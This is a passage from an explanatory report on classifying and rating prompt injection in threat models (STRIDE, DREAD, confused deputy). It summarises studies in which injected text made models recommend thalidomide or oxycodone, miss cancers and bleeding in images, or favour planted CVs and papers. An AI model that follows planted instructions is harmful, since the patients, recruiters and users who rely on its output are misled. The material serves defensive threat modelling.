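# Prompt injection as a tampering threat to language model applications, and how its damage and exploitability are rated

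## What is prompt injection, and what do threat models rate?

Prompt injection is an attack on language model applications, which are programs that send text to a large language model and show, store or act on what comes back. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker places instructions somewhere in the model's input, and the application then departs from what its developer or user intended. Chatbots are a familiar example of these applications, but others screen CVs, answer questions about company documents or sort mail.

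Engineers often work out how a language model application might fail by writing a threat model, a structured account of what the system is, what can go wrong with it and what they will do about it. They often classify prompt injection as "tampering" and rate it high for both "damage" and "exploitability". Those terms come from two checklists that Microsoft staff drew up around the turn of the century for quite different software.

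### How a prompt goes together

An email assistant might have standing instructions from its developer to summarise each message in a line or two and flag anything that needs a reply. In the morning, an office manager asks it what came in overnight, and the application fetches the new messages. One is from a paper supplier. Below the price list, it contains a request, meant for the assistant rather than the manager, to describe this offer as the best of the week.

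The application joins text from all three parties into one document, the prompt, and sends it to the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre locates the fault in this step, because developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the response as though a firm boundary had kept the two apart. The model has no such boundary. It receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Programmers dealt with an older attack, SQL injection, by having the database keep commands separate from the values they act on, but a language model receives instructions and content in a single sequence.

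Developers can mark the parts of a model's input with tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which tags assign each stretch of text to a role: system (normally the developer's instructions), user, assistant (the model's own replies) or tool (content from outside). System text outranks user text, and the model should use tool text as information but never follow it as instructions. The supplier's message would arrive under a tool tag, so the model should treat its extra sentence as information too.

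But the tags are only more tokens in the sequence, and Ye and colleagues found that models follow them poorly. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a text's role from a model's internal activations. Each training passage appeared under every tag with its wording unchanged, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. On injected text, the probes predicted the role whose style the text imitated, whatever its tag. The researchers also examined 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a language model application that can use tools, such as sending email or running code) leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but the confusion was measured before the model produced any output.

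Planted sentences don't always work, and the assistant may well summarise the paper offer accurately. Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons. The model may identify the sentence as outside content, which would protect it against any wording. Or the sentence may resemble attacks from the model's training, in which case a new phrasing could still get through. They interpret the evidence as showing that current defences rely mostly on this resemblance.

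### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The supplier sent an ordinary email without interacting with the assistant directly, and the application added the sentence to the prompt. This is *indirect injection*, where the instructions are in content the application processes, such as an email, a web page or a document. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV that a recruiter's system will later score.

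*Direct injection* comes from the person using the application. An example would be the office manager asking the assistant to drop its developer's instructions and write limericks about the finance department. The difference matters when assessing harm because it changes who the victim is. The limerick request involves only the manager and the developer, but in the supplier's case the manager is misled even though she only asked for her mail.

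People often confuse both with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own content rules, such as by persuading it to explain how to make a weapon. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, has complained of seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires combining untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get round the safety filters in the model itself.

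By that test, the supplier's sentence is plainly injection and not a jailbreak. Praising a paper offer breaks no content rule, but the praise serves the supplier when the manager asked for a summary. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, also has separate entries for the two, as a table in *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) shows. The distinction is less clear for direct injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection whenever the user's text impersonates a higher-ranking role, such as the system prompt, and a user can easily target both the developer's instructions and the model's content rules in a single message.

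### Four questions and a dotted line

Most modern threat modelling methods fit a four-question framework that Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling at Microsoft for some years, refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) insists on the exact wording of the questions because rephrasing them tends to narrow the answers.

The first question is "What are we working on?" For the email assistant, the answer would cover the mailbox, the code that builds the prompt, the model, and the screen where the summary appears. The second is "What can go wrong?" The answers include the supplier's sentence and more ordinary problems such as an outage. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack deliberately avoided the word "fix" because a team may also accept a risk, transfer it or redesign the feature. The manager's company,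 for example, might decide to accept an occasional flattering summary. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found any threats, and grew to cover whether the exercise was worth the time.

Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram, which shows people and outside systems, running code, stored data, and the data moving between them. They draw *trust boundaries* on it as dotted lines. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues define a trust boundary as the border between trusted and untrusted elements in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for Microsoft's developer magazine, and acknowledge that it is perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. Shostack (2008) gives a firmer criterion in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, which is that the two sides operate at different privilege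 levels. Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003), in an older Microsoft guide also titled *Threat Modeling*, give the rule that code should assume any data from outside its trust boundary is malicious and validate it thoroughly.

One dotted line on the assistant's diagram separates the supplier from the company's mail server. The message crosses it legitimately, since a mailbox is meant to accept mail from strangers. The problem comes later, when the application copies the message into the prompt beside the developer's instructions. An engineer can draw a dotted line there too, but the model on the other side doesn't enforce it. It is also unclear what validation would look for. A program can check that a date field holds a date, but a sentence in an email is valid email text whatever instructions it contains.

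### STRIDE: six kinds of threat

STRIDE is a checklist for answering the question "What can go wrong?" Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set it out on 1 April 1999 in *The threats to our products*, a paper for Microsoft's product teams. The paper appeared in an internal journal, *Interface*, and according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* it stayed out of public view for more than a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wanted teams to apply the list while a product was still in design. They also defined three terms. A *threat* is something undesirable that could happen to a system, a *vulnerability* is the characteristic that makes it possible, and an *attack* is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. In the email example, the threat is a slanted summary, the vulnerability is the lack of an enforced line between instruction and data, and the attack is sending the message.

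Each letter of the acronym stands for a type of threat, which Hernan and colleagues pair with the security property it violates. The last column gives examples that any email software might face.

| Threat type | What happens | Property violated | Example in an email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another user or system | Authentication | A stranger signs in as the office manager |
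| Tampering | Someone maliciously modifies data | Integrity | An intruder rewrites a stored message |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | A user denies deleting a message, and no log exists |
| Information disclosure | Information reaches people with no right to it | Confidentiality | A colleague sees summaries of the manager's private mail |
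| Denial of service | Valid users lose access to the service | Availability | A flood of messages stops the summaries |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains more power than they should have | Authorization | An ordinary user acquires an administrator's rights |

Kohnfelder and Garg describe tampering as modifying system or user data, whether or not anyone detects the change. Their examples range from altering a file to formatting a hard disk. Hernan and colleagues define integrity to mean that only appropriate people change data and system resources, and only in appropriate ways. This definition is a little wider because it also covers system resources and how a change is made.

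The six types have always overlapped. Hernan and colleagues discuss an attacker who removes an entry from a company's list of sales systems, so that a salesperson can no longer register sales. They classify this as tampering but accept that it could also be called denial of service, and they tell readers not to worry too much about the terminology.

### DREAD: five factors for a rating

A team that can't address every threat on its list has to decide which ones to address first. DREAD was Microsoft's early method for doing this. David LeBlanc, who documented DREAD with Michael Howard in the book *Writing Secure Code*, recalled on a Microsoft blog in 2007 that it came out of the security push for the company's Visual Studio programming tools. That was Microsoft's first such push, ahead of the one for Windows, which CODE Magazine's *Threat Modeling* places in February and March 2002. Microsoft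 later replaced DREAD with a "bug bar", as Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* recounts, but DREAD is still used elsewhere.

Meier and colleagues explain the five factors as questions that a team puts to each threat:

- Damage: how much harm follows if the attack succeeds?
- Reproducibility: how easily can the attacker make it work again?
- Exploitability: how easy is the attack to launch?
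- Affected users: roughly what share of users does it hit?
- Discoverability: how easy is the weakness to find?

On this scale, written for web applications in 2003, exploitability is high if a novice programmer could mount the attack in a short time, medium if a skilled programmer could mount it and then repeat the steps, and low if it takes an extremely skilled person with in-depth knowledge every time. Damage is high if the attacker can subvert the security system, run as an administrator or upload content, medium if sensitive information leaks, and low if trivial information leaks. The damage levels don't cover a prompt injection that makes a summary favor one supplier, since no information leaks and the attacker doesn't gain administrator access.

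Reproducibility and exploitability are easy to confuse. LeBlanc, who reads the R as "reliability", insists that exploitability depends on the work and access needed to launch an attack, not on how often it works once launched. Sending the assistant an email takes a minute and no special access, so by LeBlanc's account the supplier's attack is highly exploitable even if the assistant ignores the sentence nine times in ten. Those failures lower its reproducibility. Published tests of prompt injection mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, which on this reading measures reproducibility more than exploitability.

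### Classifying a threat and rating it

*DREAD Threat Modeling*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course text, treats the two checklists as complementary, with STRIDE concerning how a threat causes its damage and DREAD concerning the effects and consequences. In the six-step process of Meier and colleagues, a team identifies threats with STRIDE in step four, documents them in step five and rates them with DREAD in step six. The form for step five has a space for risk, which Meier and colleagues tell teams to leave blank. One of their worked examples is an attacker who obtains login credentials by monitoring the network. Its entry lists a target, a technique and a countermeasure in step five, and a risk rating of "High" is added in step six.

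Classifying the supplier's sentence as tampering identifies integrity as the property at stake and suggests where to look for countermeasures, but it doesn't indicate how much damage the sentence could do. If the assistant only displays summaries, the manager may overpay for paper. If it can also place orders, the same sentence could cause it to spend the company's money without her. Exploitability varies separately from both the class and the damage. Anyone can write to a public address, but if the mailbox accepts only internal mail, an attacker has to join the company or steal an employee's account.

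Combining the damage and exploitability ratings into one number hides which of them is high. Meier and colleagues give a simple version in which risk equals probability times damage, each rated from 1 to 10. A near-certain threat that does little damage (10 × 1) then scores the same as an unlikely one that does severe damage (1 × 10), though few companies would handle them alike.

Tete (2024), in *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, analyses an application built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, using Shostack's questions as the frame, STRIDE to list the threats and DREAD to rate them. Tete gives prompt injection as the example of tampering and rates its damage and exploitability as high. The classification and the two ratings are separate claims, so evidence against one would not refute the others.

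## Why is a malicious input classed as tampering, and does another category fit better?

Tete's threat model covers LLM-Doctor, a web application that assists doctors. Tete describes one threat for each STRIDE type and rates it on three of the five DREAD factors. He describes the tampering threat as malicious modification of the language model's input data.

| Threat type | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability |
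|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | High | High | Medium |
| Tampering (including prompt injection) | High | Medium | High |
| Repudiation | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Information disclosure | High | Medium | Medium |
| Denial of service | High | High | High |
| Elevation of privilege | High | Low | Low |

Denial of service, which here means flooding the application with requests, rates higher than tampering. Five of the six threats have the same damage rating, so damage hardly separates them. The table also omits affected users and discoverability. The number of affected users could matter a good deal for prompt injection, because a sentence in one email reaches one manager's summary, but the same sentence on a popular web page could reach every assistant that reads the page.

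The ratings are Tete's judgements, each supported by a short phrase rather than measurements. Tete rates tampering's damage high because of "Altered or biased model outputs", its reproducibility medium because the attacker has to understand how the model takes its input, and its exploitability high because it is a "Common attack vector". The last two reasons don't fit their headings well. How often attackers use a method is different from how little skill it takes, and Tete also gives "Common attack vector" as the reason for denial of service's high *reproducibility*. Understanding the input mechanism is a matter of skill, which the Microsoft guide by Meier and colleagues counts under exploitability. A rater who counted it there could reasonably rate tampering's exploitability "medium".

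The tampering row also covers attacks other than prompt injection. For example, an intruder modifies the input data by intercepting a doctor's question on its way to the model and changing the dose of a drug. That attack requires access to the connection or to a computer at either end, whereas anyone with an account can type a sentence into a chat box. Both attacks get the same exploitability rating because they are in the same row.

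### The argument for tampering

Tete doesn't defend the classification, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The prompt is an asset because everything the application produces depends on it. An attacker who adds their own words to the prompt changes its content. The application then does something neither its developer nor its user intended, which is a failure of integrity, the property STRIDE pairs with tampering.

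Some standard definitions support this reading. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) defines tampering as "Modifying data or code" and gives the examples of a program library on a disk and a packet crossing a local network. A prompt is data, and the developer's part of it serves some of the same functions as code.

*Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a page on MDN, Mozilla's documentation site for web developers, offers a closer precedent. Its example of tampering is someone changing a hidden input field in a checkout form. A careless online shop might keep a price in such a field, and the buyer's browser sends it back with the order. The buyer is using their own computer and is entitled to submit the form, but changing the field is still tampering because the shop relied on the value coming back unchanged. Hostile input from a legitimate user can therefore count as tampering, even if the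 attacker hasn't broken into anything.

Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) go further in *LLM in the Middle*. They reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences for systems that use large language models, and rewrote the STRIDE definitions to suit those systems. Their definition of tampering includes manipulating a model's inputs, outputs, training data and configuration files. Any prompt injection is tampering under that definition, but only because it counts manipulating inputs as tampering, which is the point in dispute.

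### What exactly did the attacker modify?

The paper supplier's email from the previous section, with its planted request to call the offer the best of the week, is hard to classify as tampering because the stored message is exactly what the supplier sent. A checksum (a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file does) would match. A digital signature, which shows who produced a file and that nobody has changed it since, would also pass, because the supplier wrote every word.

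The supplier's email leaves the developer's instructions in the prompt word for word, and it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The application added the supplier's text to the prompt by design, as it would have done with any other email. This differs from the checkout form, where the buyer replaced a value the shop had set.

It is also hard to say whether the supplier's message was unauthorized. The public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *tampering* as an "intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. The supplier had permission to write to a mailbox that exists to receive mail from strangers, just as a job candidate has permission to submit a CV. That permission does not extend to directing the assistant, and the office manager would say that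 she never gave the supplier permission to do so. But mail systems record only who may send and who may read, so an administrator cannot set them to let someone write to the mailbox but not instruct the assistant.

The output did change, and with it the application's behaviour. The glossary's phrase "intended behavior" covers this, and its two notions of integrity help explain the disagreement. NIST defines data as having integrity when it has been modified only in a specified and authorised manner. A system has *system integrity* when it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. The supplier's email leaves the integrity of the mailbox data intact but reduces that of the assistant as a system.

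The tampering label therefore fits if tampering means changing what a system does, but not, at least for the supplier's email, if it means changing stored or transmitted data. The first meaning is broad enough to also cover a flood of requests or an intruder who acquires an administrator's rights, since both change what a system does. Under that meaning, the word no longer separates prompt injection from most of the other rows in Tete's table.

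Some injections involve tampering in the narrow sense. An attacker could break into an honest supplier's website and add a sentence to its price list, or an employee could edit a shared document without permission. A checksum would catch either change, and the owner could restore the original from a copy. But the break-in only puts the text where the assistant will read it. The assistant would respond the same way if the website's owner had written the sentence.

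Direct injection fits the narrow sense of tampering no better. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a post by GTKlondike for the security community AI Village, lists seven vulnerabilities of a typical application. The first is "Modify System prompt (prompt injection)", in which users overwrite the developer's controls. Yet the post defines tampering as malicious change to persistent data, such as database records, or to data in transit, and a user who types a message changes neither. The system prompt stays in place and the user's text follows it, so "modify" can only refer to the system prompt's effect on the model.

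### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The wording of the European Union's AI Act avoids some of this difficulty. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Its fifth paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit a weakness to change a system's "use, outputs or performance". This wording covers attacks that alter no data. A slanted answer is an altered output, which is also the harm that Tete's damage rating names.

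The paragraph may not cover every prompt injection. A candidate who hides instructions in a CV is a third party to the recruiter's software. But a recruiter who types an injection into the firm's own tool is a user, and counts as an unauthorised third party only on a generous reading.

The paragraph then lists vulnerabilities specific to AI: data poisoning and model poisoning (corrupting the training data or pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection isn't among them. Adversarial examples come closest, since the European Commission's text describes them as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. But developers train models to follow instructions, so a model that follows a planted one is doing roughly what it was trained to do. Its error is in whose instruction it followed. A lawyer could call that a mistake or classify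 it under "model flaws". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the Act's legal terms with the language of machine learning research, and "mistake" is one of the terms that needs clarifying.

The duty covers only high-risk systems. Software that screens CVs probably counts, because employment is one of the fields concerned, but an assistant that summarises office mail probably doesn't. The duty is not yet in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change, and its recitals mention delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

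### Spoofing, elevation of privilege, or several letters at once

Others who have applied STRIDE to language models have classified prompt injection differently. The security company Sophos published a table of attacks on AI systems that lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering, but the text of the same article aligns it with spoofing and information disclosure.

Information disclosure describes a possible result of an injection, and the supplier's email discloses nothing. Spoofing is a more interesting suggestion because it concerns how the attack works. In the role confusion experiments of Ye and colleagues, injected text passed as coming from the role whose style it imitated. If injection works this way, a stranger's text passes for the user's or the developer's, which is close to STRIDE's idea of posing as another user or system. The fit is imperfect because spoofing ordinarily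 defeats an identity check, such as a login, and the model performs none. The supplier also sent the email under its own name.

Elevation of privilege fits well when the application can take actions. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines it as "Manipulating a system to gain unauthorized privileges". If the email assistant can place orders, the supplier may be able to get one placed without having an account in the purchasing system. According to NCC Group's *Analyzing AI application threat models*, an attacker who can induce a model to call other software can use that software's functions as though they were directly available. If the assistant can only write summaries, however, the supplier has hardly any privilege to gain.

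Reclassifying the attack as elevation of privilege would change its rating in Tete's table, which has one set of ratings for each threat category. Tete rates elevation of privilege low for exploitability, because it depends on the existing security controls, and low for reproducibility, because it may require several vulnerabilities together. The exploitability of the supplier's email would therefore drop from high to low, even though neither the email nor the assistant had changed.

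Moia and colleagues assign several categories to a single threat instead of choosing one. They also score each threat on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. For an application that retrieves malicious content from a web page, they record tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, with a score of 5.9. For an agent that reads an email with a hidden instruction and then carries out something harmful, they add elevation of privilege, and the score is 7.1. Both attacks are indirect injection, but only the agent can execute the instruction on the victim's system, so the additional category reflects the design of the application more than the attacker's method.

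This is a sensible record of what might go wrong, but it doesn't identify what kind of attack prompt injection is. The description of the web page attack mentions only a change in the model's behaviour. The letters for disclosure and denial of service must stand for harms that could follow from that change, and those harms would differ in another application.

### The confused deputy and the comparison with SQL injection

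In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) proposed describing prompt injection in terms of the *confused deputy*, a concept from outside STRIDE. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose an office print server can read every file, and a clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll asks the server to print it. If the server checks only its own permissions, the clerk gets the payroll. Programmers can fix this by having the server check the clerk's permissions instead.

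An email assistant is in a similar position to the print server because it can read the manager's mail and perhaps spend the company's money, while the supplier can do neither. But the fix for the print server depends on knowing who made the request. The model receives the supplier's request in the same sequence of tokens as the manager's, with no reliable sign of who wrote which words. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and argues that developers can reduce the risk and its impact but can't eliminate the risk. A system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

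The description works best for agents. In the typical case David C describes, an attacker with few privileges gets a component with more privileges to make a privileged request. A flattering summary involves no such request. The same post also uses a looser wording, about coercing a system into a function that benefits the attacker, which covers both the summary and the candidate whose hidden text gets a CV approved for interview. But it is too broad, like the wide sense of tampering, because most attacks benefit the attacker somehow.

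David C mainly criticises the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, but the comparison also helps to explain why "tampering" suits SQL injection better. In SQL injection, a developer has written a database command with a gap for a value, such as a customer's name. If the application pastes whatever a visitor types into the gap, text that contains SQL syntax can turn the command into a different one. An investigator could compare the intended command with the one that ran and point to the alteration, because SQL's grammar determines which parts are commands and which are values. With a parameterised query, the standard remedy, the database never interprets the value as an instruction.

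A prompt has no grammar of that kind, so there is no correct parse to compare with the actual one. David C groups SQL injection with cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a script to run in someone else's web page, and buffer overflows, where data spills past the memory set aside for it. In each, the machine processes data and instructions differently, so a remedy can enforce the distinction. Detecting injections, training models to prioritize the proper instructions, and marking untrusted text all try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. For this reason, David C thinks it very possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection.

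Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, explains the name "prompt injection" by its similarity to SQL injection, since input is confused with code in both. Shostack also calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable", and so largely agrees with the NCSC about the attack itself. The NCSC's worry about the comparison is that someone with years of experience in web security may hear "injection" and expect a counterpart to the parameterised query.

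According to David C, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now adding generative AI to most applications, and a similar wave of breaches could follow if they don't design those applications with prompt injection in mind.

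### A letter of its own

PHANTOM-B, which Shostack published in July 2026, is a checklist modelled on STRIDE for the parts of a system that use a language model. The P stands for prompt injection, and the other letters stand for hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a summary of a conference talk that August, presents the list as a complement to STRIDE, which still applies to the whole system. Microsoft, where STRIDE began, also gives prompt injection its own category when it rates reported AI flaws.

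With a separate letter, a team doesn't have to decide what the attacker modified. Shostack goes further and says that the letters are meant "as prompts, rather than categories". A prompt here is a reminder to look for something, and a team may well find a threat that it then struggles to classify. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack contrasts this approach with lists of general vulnerabilities, which can't show a team how its own architecture will fail.

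People have long used STRIDE both to classify threats and to find them. Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, STRIDE* (September 2007) explained that the company's staff "classify threats" with the acronym. A week later, the post with the STRIDE chart described it as part of how Microsoft taught people to get from a diagram to a set of threats, because the company had found that this method worked better than asking them to brainstorm.

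Much of the argument over tampering depends on how a team uses the letters. If they are reminders, the team can think of prompt injection under tampering or spoofing, as long as it thinks of it. If the team then uses the letter to look up a rating or choose a defence, it is treating the letter as a category, and a poor fit can mislead it.

Shostack describes the attack as a failure of controls. In one example, a language model approves expense claims. An employee adds a persuasive anecdote about lenient managers to a claim for an expensive hotel, and the claim goes through because no other control is in place. The mistake was relying on the model to judge whether its own input was safe, instead of having a real separation between code and data. Nobody altered a record or logged in as someone else. Whichever STRIDE category applies, an auditor would probably begin by asking why the model's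 approval was enough to release the money.

### How each label leads to a different defence

The defences that usually go with a label show its consequences most clearly. The last column of this table covers the supplier's email, first with an assistant that only writes summaries and then with one that can also place orders.

| Label | Diagnosis | Usual defence | Effect on the supplier's email |
|---|---|---|---|
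| Tampering with data | Someone changed data without permission | Checksums, signatures, control over who can write | None, because the message is genuine |
| Spoofing | One party's text passes for another's | Proof of identity, and marks showing where text came from | Confirms the sender, but the model may follow the text anyway |
| Elevation of privilege, or confused deputy | The application uses its authority for the wrong party | Fewer privileges while it handles untrusted text | Blocks the order, leaves the slanted summary |
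| Prompt injection as its own type | The model may follow instructions in any text it reads | None built into the label | Depends on what the team decides |

The defences against tampering are the least useful here. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Tampering (STRIDE)*, a US government page for software teams, recommends digital signatures and hashed message authentication codes, which are checksums that only the holder of a secret key can produce. These work well for detecting changes made to a message on the way, but they don't detect that a message was already hostile when its author wrote it.

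Tete's list of remedies has the same problem. Against tampering, LLM-Doctor has "input validation and content integrity checks". An integrity check can't flag text that nobody altered, and validation has no fixed format to test a sentence against. The paper's section on prompt injection has more relevant suggestions, including paraphrasing the untrusted text to break up planted instructions and enclosing it in delimiters. Tete writes that delimiters force the model to treat the text strictly as data, which is too strong, since models in the role confusion experiments often took text for something other than what its tag indicated. Tete's list also includes the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires, but as the remedy for elevation of privilege, so a developer who looked up prompt injection under tampering wouldn't find it.

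In the threat tables of Moia and colleagues, an insider who manipulates the private documents an application draws on and an outsider who plants instructions on a web page both get the letters for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Yet the recommended defences have almost nothing in common. Those against the insider include strict access control, encryption, strong authentication and checks on where data came from. Those against the web page are mainly detection of malicious input, careful prompt formatting, sanitisation and validation. A team therefore couldn't choose between the two sets of defences from the letters alone.

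For the agent that receives a malicious email, Moia and colleagues recommend the same input handling, plus isolating the environment where code runs and giving the software minimum permissions. In this pair of cases, the elevation of privilege label does come with a useful defence.

Writers who start from the application's architecture tend to recommend limiting privilege, whatever they call the attack. GTKlondike draws three trust boundaries around the model, separating it from users and outside content, from the functions it can call, and from private data. Prompt injection crosses the first, where GTKlondike concedes that there is "Not a lot we can do directly". GTKlondike recommends controls at the other two, where ordinary software can treat the model's output as untrusted and restrict the data and actions the model requests. NCC Group similarly advises keeping models that take in arbitrary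 input away from any resource an attacker shouldn't reach.

David C turns this into a rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online discussion. While a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant reading the supplier's email then couldn't place orders on the company's behalf, because the supplier can't. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so it holds even if the model follows the planted sentence. The rule makes the assistant somewhat less useful, since a manager might reasonably want it to read a quotation and place the order.

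For an application that can act, then, the confused deputy is a better guide than tampering, because it directs attention to what the application is allowed to do and on whose behalf. It is much less useful when the application only produces text. The assistant needs no special privilege to tell the manager that one offer is the best of the week, and reducing its privileges won't make the summary accurate. Tampering, in the sense of lost system integrity, is still a fair description of that case. Tete's damage rating also describes that case, since "Altered or biased model outputs" mentions neither tools nor stolen data.

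## What harm can an altered or biased answer do by itself?

An email assistant that only writes summaries can't spend money or delete files. If the paper supplier's planted request works, the summary calls one offer the best of the week, and any harm depends on what the office manager does next. Tete nevertheless rates the damage from "Altered or biased model outputs" as high. LLM-Doctor's readers are doctors, and a wrong sentence about a drug could affect a patient's treatment. Researchers have also used medical questions for some of the clearest tests of how far planted text can change an answer.

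### Medical advice and medical images

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). They wrote 12 scenarios, including a patient with a tension headache and a pregnant woman with nausea, and gave each conversation six turns. In the attacked versions, software added instructions to the patient's message at the third turn. These promoted a particular substance, ranging from red ginseng to the opioid oxycodone and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. Each model went through each scenario three times with the injection and three times without, for a total of 108 conversations of each kind.

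At the fourth turn, the models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of the 108 control conversations. The patient then asked about safety, and at the sixth turn 75 of the attacked conversations still contained the bad advice. The attack doesn't account for all of it, because 10 of the 36 control conversations in the opioid scenarios also contained mildly inappropriate advice by then.

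Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, with five runs each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attacked runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four, while none did so without the attack. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that these models could recommend the drug when attacked. All three companies have released newer models since.

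In these tests, the attacker has to change the patient's message on its way to the model, for example through a malicious browser extension. This is tampering even in the narrow sense, and it requires more access than sending an email. The 94% success rate applies only once the attacker has that access.

Images can carry instructions too. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, 2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of melanomas. They asked four models to describe the images and tried 594 times to make the models report a cancer as healthy tissue, with the instruction either in the text of the request or in an image.

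| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The middle column matters as much as the last. Clusmann and colleagues chose lesions that looked highly suspicious, and the models still missed between a sixth and two fifths of them without any attack. A hospital that relied on these models alone would already have had a serious problem. The injection raised the miss rate by 35 to 67 percentage points, depending on the model.

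Every image in that experiment showed a cancer, so it couldn't reveal false alarms. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested for both missed findings and false alarms. It used 100 video clips of surgery and endoscopy across eight tasks, such as spotting a polyp or a surgical sponge. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models tested, fell from 80% to 45% when the injection was in the text prompt, and to 50% when a misleading caption stayed on the video throughout. In a smaller test on bleeding, false captions made the models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. The share of clips without bleeding that Qwen 2.5-VL judged correctly fell from 70% to 3% with the false caption.

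### Answers that look wrong and answers that look normal

A surgeon who reads "no bleeding" can check by looking at the patient, and anyone in the room might notice the misleading caption on the screen. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues therefore tried less conspicuous captions, including one styled like ordinary device information. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly withstood that version, detecting bleeding in 93% of the clips where it was present, compared with 77% under the conspicuous caption. The figure for OpenAI's o4-mini-high was 50% under both.

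A doctor would immediately recognise an altered answer recommending thalidomide in pregnancy as dangerous, though a patient might not. Advice to give red ginseng to someone with diabetes is harder to spot because it sounds like something a cautious adviser might suggest. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the ginseng injections succeeded in all 45 conversations, and the advice was still present at the sixth turn in 41 of them. The pregnancy injections succeeded in 15 of 18 conversations and lasted to the sixth turn in 11. The clinicians on the team also classed some of the ginseng advice as high harm, since a patient with cancer or active bleeding might put off proper treatment.

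In hiring, too, a biased ranking is harder to notice when the applicants are similar. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026), a red-teaming case study, used three invented CVs for a computational linguist job and hid text in the CV of a man who had only worked as a supermarket cashier. If a screening tool ranked him first, a recruiter who opened his CV would see that something had gone wrong. But if the tool swaps two applicants with similar experience, either order looks reasonable, and the recruiter has no reason to open the CVs.

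The office manager is in that second position. The supplier's offer might be the best of the week. She could check whether the planted sentence slanted the summary by comparing it with one the assistant wrote without that sentence, but she doesn't have that version. Researchers have both versions in controlled tests, so they can detect a slant that readers can't.

### Hidden instructions in papers under review

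Scientific peer review offers many such comparisons, because reviewers give numerical scores and some conferences publish them. Some researchers have already tried to bias AI reviews. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints (papers posted before review) with hidden instructions, often asking for a favourable assessment.

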